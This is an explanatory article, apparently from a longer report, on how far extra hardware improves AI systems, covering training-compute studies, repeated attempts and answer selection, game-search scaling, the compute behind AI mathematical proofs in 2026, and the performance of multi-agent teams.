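The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing. The period term captures methods that the whole field shares. The company term captures a developer's own techniques, such as better data or using a stronger model as a teacher. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model.

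Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32 percent of the differences in performance. Shared progress and company technique together accounted for 21 percent, and the remaining 47 percent was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounted for 45 percent. Company technique alone accounted for 14 to 18 percent in these two groups.

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Llama 2 70B, which the imaginary company could have trained on the 40 nodes in 76 days, scored 30 percent. The formula predicts a score of 68 percent with a hundred times the compute and nothing else changed. The effect is weaker for large models. In the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, each tenfold increase added only 0.47. At that rate, the same hundredfold increase would bring the score to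 52 percent.

Skill can offset much of a hardware advantage. Even after the formula adjusts for company and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the imaginary company trains its new model badly, it could lose most of the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in hardware.

According to the study's best-known result, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models, the highest-scoring models of their time. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent and, by their figures, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency compared with other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3.

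The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, is an outside estimate and is probably too high. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total in early 2025. A run four times as large would need at least 800,000 GPUs for the same length of time. Even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points under the formula. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from such estimates, and compute was still the largest source of progress at the frontier.

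Below the frontier, technique mattered more. Shared technical progress alone cut the training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Among the major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that could score 15 percent fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

The study leaves out reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering, and it ends in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues warned that progress at the frontier might slow significantly if compute grew more slowly.

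### The fall in loss since early 2026

The OpenAI post charts the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus one unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

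The ratio is so large partly because loss fell so slowly in the first period. As thezvi noted, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later training and longer reasoning. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 per year, so the recent pace is less than three times the long-run average.

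Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, also falls sharply with an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That model scored well above Anthropic's best public model on the company's index of ability.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov tested this on the 19 open models and got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The curve may also be distorted because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made then. That could make the first line too flat, but would not explain why the loss fell so fast in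 2026.

### How much of the acceleration is hardware

The 2020 power law gives a rough estimate of how much compute it would take to get such a fall from more compute alone. At the new pace, the loss would go from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year, which would take about 45 times as much compute, compared with only 1.6 times as much for the fall to 0.878 at the old pace. These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from different models and a different kind of text. Still, 45-fold growth is far above the fourfold yearly growth Epoch AI estimated for the largest training runs.

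A company can increase the compute for one run much faster than it buys chips if its earlier runs were small, as OpenAI's were. In October 2025, Transformer reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of GPUs and had found cheaper ways to improve its models than making them bigger. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this pause can explain the acceleration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the accumulated research, and then made its runs larger with hardware it had not yet used for them.

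OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute. Its chart shows the models by date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the acceleration came from hardware.

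The evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to methods. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many of them far less, as 机器之心 reported. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If Anthropic's training runs had started at GPT-4's level of compute in 2023 and grown fourfold per year, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by 2026. McCandlish credits algorithms for many of the recent gains, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

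METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was using more computing power, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled this out as the cause of the speed-up. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

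The imaginary company's 4,000 nodes can supply 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which equals the limit. The company has enough hardware to train most of the Claude models of 2026, but it could not reproduce them without Anthropic's methods and data.

Finding better methods also takes hardware. McCandlish's figure covers single training runs, not the experiments that come before them. In the 90 days that one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take, the 4,000 nodes could instead complete a hundred runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each testing a different idea. Some of those ideas would help more in a large run than in a small one, as in Davidson's example, and the gain would then come from the method and the hardware together.

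## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts at one problem

The imaginary company can also get better answers from its existing model by using more compute on each question. Engineers call this test-time compute, as opposed to training compute. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it replies, or it can attempt the same problem many times. Extra nodes speed up a long chain only slightly, because its tokens must be generated one after another. Separate attempts don't depend on each other, so 4,000 nodes can run a hundred times as many at once as 40 nodes can.

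### Reasoning for longer

With a longer chain of reasoning, a model does more calculation per question and stores the intermediate results as text it can read. The model can also go back and correct mistakes, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) lists among the benefits of long reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o3 in 2025, the company reported that o3's performance kept improving as it was given more time to reason.

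The wait for an answer grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) gives 50 tokens per second as a typical speed, so ten minutes of reasoning produces 30,000 tokens. Moving the model from 40 nodes to 4,000 would hardly shorten the wait. *Parason* (2026) describes how developers try to shorten it by splitting the reasoning into branches that run in parallel. This works only for steps that do not need each other's results.

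A model's context window (the most text it can take into account at once) limits how long it can reason. Rybin mentions a window of 400,000 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens per second would fill in a little over two hours. To continue past that point, the system has to condense the earlier work. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse, a problem known as overthinking, according to earlier studies cited in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

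### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a certain problem in one attempt. It fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 1 percent, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore 63 percent.

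| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.996% | 63% | 0 |

This is the best case for the hardware claim, since with a hundred times as many machines, a model that nearly always fails can usually succeed. But the formula applies to one problem with a known *p*. A model that scores 1 percent on a whole test may have a 1 percent chance on every question, or it may solve one question in a hundred every time and never solve the others. In the second case, a hundred attempts still give 1 percent. All the attempts come from the same weights, so they tend to share gaps and misconceptions.

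Rybin estimated in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 0.4 percent of minor open problems in mathematics in one attempt. If every attempt at every problem had a 0.4 percent chance of success, 250 attempts at each would solve 63 percent of them. Rybin thinks that, for the most part, the model can solve 0.4 percent of the problems and would fail at the rest however often it tried, but wants more experiments.

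The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave an open model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, and checked the repairs with each project's own tests. The model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and 56 percent at least once with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43 percent in one attempt.

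That is a large gain, but far less than the formula would give if every problem were equally hard. With *p* = 15.9 percent throughout, ten attempts would already have solved 82 percent of the problems. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once, which they call coverage, usually follows a different curve:

coverage = exp(*a* × *k*<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the two results above has *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. It predicts 27 percent for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6 percent, and about 70 percent for 2,500. The tenfold increase to 2,500 attempts would add only 14 percentage points.

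The flattening comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. If *p*, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. Progress is slower still if more of the problems have a tiny *p*. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, likewise derives a measure of failure that falls as a power of the number of attempts.

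Repeated attempts don't help when *p* is zero or close to it. Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. On the same set, repeated attempts raised the share of problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 0.02 to 7.1 percent.

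Repeated attempts can still save money. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more of the software problems than one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and cost $10.80 in total, compared with $39 for GPT-4o. When Brown and colleagues held the compute constant, a model with 8 billion weights beat one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, because it could make more attempts. On competitive programming, however, the larger model almost always did better.

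### Finding the right answer among many

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user also needs to know which attempt that is. Brown and colleagues had an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model answer 128 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was right on 82.9 percent of them after 100 attempts and 98.44 percent after 10,000. They also tried to choose one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. The best method picked a right answer on 40.50 percent of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41 percent with 10,000, a gain of less than one point from a hundred times as much compute.

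Majority voting stops improving because it converges on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 percent, and various others the rest of the time. Twenty attempts have a 99 percent chance of including the right answer, but the common wrong answer will usually get more votes, and with 1,000 attempts it will win almost every time. If no wrong answer came up more than 5 percent of the time, voting over that many attempts would almost always pick the right one.

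A model acting as judge does not have to follow the majority, but its errors matter more as right answers become rarer. If 1 percent of attempts are right, and the judge approves 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, then among 10,000 attempts it approves 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones. An approved answer is therefore right only 15 percent of the time, and running a million attempts doesn't change that share. For 99 percent of approved answers to be right, the judge could approve only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers. Asking several judges helps if their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

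A proof checker meets that standard. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a program tests every logical step against fixed rules. It does not test whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but a person has to check that only once per problem, however many attempts the model makes. Software tests are less reliable because a faulty program can still pass them.

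In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 groups of mathematical results, many with Lean proofs. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, it soon withdrew three, all from the part of the release without Lean proofs.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Most work varies in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. If a model writes many drafts of a report and their quality follows a bell curve, the best draft gets better as the number of drafts rises, but more and more slowly. The table gives these gains in standard deviations (SDs) above the model's average draft.

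| Drafts | Average gain with a perfect judge | Average gain if the judge's scores correlate 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The last column is calculated from the correlation *r* between the judge's scores and true quality. If both follow bell curves, a draft that scores *s* SDs above the mean is, on average, *r* × *s* SDs above the mean in true quality. The top-scoring draft out of a hundred scores about 2.5 SDs above the mean, so with *r* = 0.5 the gain is about 1.25 SDs. A judge with that correlation gains less from 10,000 drafts than a perfect judge does from 100, and a judge whose scores were unrelated to quality would gain nothing.

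These SDs measure the spread among one model's drafts, not among people, so a gain of 2.5 SDs does not equal 2.5 × 15 IQ points. If the drafts are all about equally good, even the best of a thousand will be barely better than the average one.

### Long chains against many attempts

Studies seem to disagree on whether a fixed number of tokens is better used for one long chain of reasoning or for many attempts. Rybin took an OpenAI curve showing how success rises with each doubling of reasoning tokens and compared it with the gain from taking the best of several attempts. Longer reasoning did better. *Understanding Performance Gap* reports the opposite for competition mathematics and coding, where independent attempts beat "sequential" ones.

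In Rybin's case, the model keeps working on one line of thought before it answers, while in the other study it writes a complete solution, reads it, and then writes another. According to that study, much of the loss comes from a lack of exploration, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to stay close to them.

Independent attempts have the opposite weakness. None of them can use what another has discovered (*BatchParScale*, 2026). Suppose a proof needs three ideas in a row, and the model has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. A complete attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. But if a checker can confirm each idea on its own, and later attempts start from the ideas already found, the model needs an average of ten tries per idea, or 30 short tries in all. Extra machines can share the tries for each idea, but the model must still find the three ideas in order.

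Commercial "pro" modes probably combine longer reasoning with repeated attempts. xAI described its Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents whose outputs are then cross-evaluated, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. OpenAI and Google have not published how theirs are structured. Rybin guesses that roughly 5 to 100 copies of the standard model run in parallel, and that the system then merges their ideas and refines the result. By Rybin's figures, GPT-5.5 Pro cost $270 per million tokens, nine times as much as the standard version.

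### Scores and costs on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for studying the effect of test-time compute because ARC Prize, the organization behind them, publishes costs alongside scores. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on 100 puzzles from the first version of its ARC-AGI test. With 6 attempts per puzzle, the model used 33 million tokens and scored 75.7 percent. With 1,024 attempts, it used 5.7 billion tokens and scored 87.5 percent. Using 172 times as much computation cut the failure rate by about half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, because most of the extra work ran in parallel.

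ARC Prize later put the cost of the larger setting at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year after the test, GPT-5.2 Pro, a better model, scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per puzzle. That was slightly higher than the score from 1,024 attempts, at roughly one 390th of the price.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* also connects the results of each model at different levels of reasoning, and these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. The later, harder ARC-AGI-2 allows a comparison between standard models and their more expensive modes. There's An AI For That, a site that collects developers' results, lists these scores:

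| Standard model | Score | With the pro or "deep think" mode | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 | 31.1% | 45.1% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 37% |

ARC Prize reports that GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle against $1.90 for the standard model, about eight times as much for a gain of 1.3 points. Gemini's Deep Think mode cost $77.16 against $0.81, or 95 times as much for a gain of 14 points. We can't tell from the higher price how many attempts the system made, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the compute. In April 2026, the standard GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 percent, overtaking GPT-5.4 Pro, which came seven weeks earlier.

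ARC Prize reports that the winner of its 2025 contest, a system built for the test, scored 24.0 percent at a cost of only $0.20 per puzzle.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI into small games with unknown rules and counts its actions, so trying everything is a poor strategy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, brute-force methods still need many more actions than people, while leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

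FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each, and eight different problems between them. If the model had had the same chance on every problem, the two runs together should have solved about eleven. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that one run of the newer GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15, while all earlier runs of all models combined had solved 13.

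### Chess, Go and Hex

Board games have the longest record of what extra search is worth. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and a faster computer lets it look further. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, in which the difference *d* between two players predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

Around 1980, Ken Thompson took Belle, a chess machine he had helped build, and had versions with different search depths play each other. Each additional half-move of look-ahead added roughly 200 rating points but required searching about six times as many positions, so each doubling of the search added nearly 80 points. At that rate, a hundredfold increase adds about 510 points and gives the faster program an expected score of 95 percent against the slower one. Modern engines gain less from each doubling, partly because the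 strongest programs draw many of their games.

In 2016, DeepMind reported ratings for its Go program AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine with 8 GPUs and 3,140 on a cluster with 176 GPUs, a gain of about 56 points per doubling of GPUs. The cluster won 77 percent of its games against the single machine. Increasing the number of GPUs to 280 added only 28 more points.

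Better training did far more than extra hardware. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine with 4 TPUs, won all 100 games against the version that had used 48 TPUs to beat the champion Lee Sedol. Search still mattered a great deal to the new program, which had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network ranked highest.

In 2021, Andy Jones used the board game Hex to measure how training compute trades off against search during play. Jones trained many programs of different sizes on small boards and had them play each other with different amounts of search. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much compute during play. Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Those are the same odds as in a lottery where each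 player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. With a hundred times the compute, a player would win that lottery 100 times out of 101.

Training uses compute once, while search uses it on every move. Suppose the trade-off between training and search compute in Hex also held for the language model with 90 billion weights that the company could train on 40 nodes. An answer of 30,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. Increasing the training compute from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then save as much compute as it used after about 1.8 billion answers. A popular chatbot may reach that number quickly, but for a single hard problem, searching longer takes less compute than training more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes the compute for both training and answering in language models that make repeated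 attempts. It favors training on more text than would be best for a model that answers only once.

Games are a favorable case because the rules determine who has won and a program can play millions of practice games. Most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rules for deciding whether an answer is right.

### The compute behind the mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematical answers can be checked, and in 2026 AI systems made their most striking use of test-time compute in mathematics. The companies' disclosures about that compute range from exact token counts to nothing.

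In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of test-time compute, but did not state in the announcement what the original proof cost. Rybin estimated the cost from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. If the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the summary, it had at most 2 million tokens, which would cost no more than $100 at the highest price Rybin knew of for running a standard model.

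OpenAI followed in the summer with ten results on long-standing problems. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at public prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That figure covers only the solved problems, and Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. In a comment that appears in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each.

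Anthropic gave a fuller account of an August result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. A research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of these zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6 percent. Its first 650 ideas all failed. An employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. The whole effort took 31 million output tokens. The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows that one copy worked for three and a half hours on an idea that led nowhere, then found another use for the same mathematical object. So the 650 failures did not mean that *p* was zero, but the later attempts also pursued ideas much further.

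The largest disclosed effort is OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time, reached a solution in 88 hours, and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits with an outside calculation. Willison priced the 300 billion tokens for all the problems in the project at $15 million, and at that rate the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

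If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a single chain of reasoning. At that speed, one agent would have needed a hundred years to write as much as all of them did together. The agents exchanged messages, so they worked as a team rather than making 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI also switched them to a better version of the model during the run.

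The imaginary company could generate that much text. If each node matched the DeepSeek service's 22,300 tokens per second, the old cluster could generate 130 billion tokens in under two days, and the 4,000 nodes could do so in 24 minutes. But in 24 minutes no single chain would get much beyond 70,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is also far weaker than the model OpenAI used, so there is no reason to expect the 130 billion tokens to include a proof.

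Nearly all of the results in the October release came from one agent with one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result as equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. One of the exceptions to the one-agent, one-prompt approach was a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI did not publish a separate compute figure for it.

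The model tried about 4,000 problems to get those 372 groups of results, and by OpenAI's count it fully solved 63 percent of the 372. If the failures took as long as the successes, the project used 12,000 hours of Pro compute, or about 32 hours per group of results. By the same conversion, the project would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, not far below the cost of the single Navier–Stokes proof. Spreading attempts over thousands of problems yielded far more results for the money, though OpenAI could not choose in advance which problems the model would solve.

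Outsiders have no compute figures for the two most famous proofs of the autumn. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* dates OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, to October 18 and its Lean version to the next day, but reports no cost or number of agents. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took around six weeks, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the Lean proof at 17 million lines. Neither article gives a token count, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge guided Claude throughout, so even a token count would not show how much of the proof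 came from computing power.

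## Running many copies as a team

OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged messages while they worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, so one agent could build on what another had found. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and seeing the results. The imaginary company could organize copies of its model in the same way. If a node generates 22,300 tokens per second and each copy writes 50 per second, the 40 nodes can run about 18,000 copies at once and the 4,000 nodes about 1.8 million. All the copies have the same weights, so none is smarter than the others. How much they can achieve together depends on the task and how they share the work.

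### Four ways to organize a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Suppose the task is to judge whether a company is worth buying.

In an independent team, each agent works on the question alone, and a final step merges the reports. In the teams Kim and colleagues tested, this step only joined the reports together, without comparing them or taking a vote. Repeated attempts at one problem are useful when there is a way to pick out the best attempt, but these teams had no way to do that.

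In a team with a central coordinator, one agent divides the task among the others. If the task is to research a company, the coordinator might assign one worker to the company's official filings, another to the news and a third to its operations. The workers report only to the coordinator, which checks and combines their findings and may send the workers back for another round.

A peer-to-peer team has no coordinator. The agents read each other's findings and debate them for several rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also contact each other directly.

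### Why coordination grows with the team

A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500, so multiplying the number of agents by ten multiplies the number of pairs by roughly 100. These counts are upper limits on how many pairs communicate, since most pairs may never need to exchange messages.

A coordinator reduces the links to one per worker, but all communication then passes through a single agent. If each worker sends a report of 1,000 tokens, 400 workers fill a context window of 400,000 tokens in one round. The workers also have to wait while the coordinator reads. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists other costs that agent teams share with computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same work and delays caused by the slowest member.

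Messages also lose information. An agent that has read 50,000 tokens of filings and sends a summary of 500 may leave out the one detail that a colleague needs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the sender has read and worked out, and *M* the message it writes. Then

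*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message *M* made from *C* cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does, so an ideal reader of *C* would do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, using models from three families. They gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens for reasoning. A single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

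The theorem compares the message with what a perfect reader could get from the full text, but real models overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up with a single agent when that agent makes poor use of its context. A team can also read more text than fits into one context window, in which case no single agent has all of *C*.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the broadest comparison of team structures. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with a structure and one of six benchmarks. Every system, whether a single agent or a team, got the same total compute, on average 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so the members of a team had to split it.

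| Benchmark | Success of one agent | Change with the best team structure | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
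| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. Across all the benchmarks and team structures, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent, also in relative terms.

Financial analysis divides easily because several agents can study different sources at once. A single agent ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. Planning in Minecraft, by contrast, is a chain of short steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary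 work.

The study's most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the break-even point where

0.040 − 0.236*b* = 0

Here *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The solution is *b* = 0.17, a success rate of about 45 percent. Above that threshold, more agents tend to lower performance. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some results in the table don't fit this pattern. Peer-to-peer teams gained 5.6 percent on office tasks, where a single agent was well above the threshold, and teams with a coordinator lost 19.2 percent on command-line tasks, where a single agent was well below it.

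On software repairs and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 cases, though each case was based on only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not as a universal law.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator hold this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 53.7 percent for teams with a coordinator and 53.4 percent for single agents. Central checking did help, but the difference in failure rates is far smaller than the difference between 17.2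 and 4.4.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success from the model, the task and the structure. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for only about 37 percent of the variation in success (an R-squared of 0.373). A much simpler formula, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best structure for 87 percent of the configurations not used in the fitting.

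Kim and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed token budget, with at most nine agents, so their results do not show that adding machines fails. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. If the single agent and the whole team each have 4,800 tokens, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the team has about 110. They conclude that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. But the imaginary company has a hundred times the compute it had before, so it can give each of 100 agents as much as the single agent had.

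### Letting the budget grow

When a larger team also gets more compute, the results range from no gain to large gains. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent completed 73.9 percent of a set of simulated household tasks, the same share as the single agent. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that going from 64 to 256 agents made no significant difference to quality, and that about 45 percent of the 256 agents chose to sit idle. However, the quality score was already 0.96 out of 1 with 64 agents, so there was almost no room for improvement.

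*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used much harder tasks. The Microsoft researchers asked agents to recreate five large programs, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc, without internet access and within six hours. One agent passed 19.3 percent of the tests on average, a team of 32 passed 26.5 percent and a team of 128 passed 28.8 percent.

For pandoc they went up to 1,024 agents:

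| Agents | Tests passed after six hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

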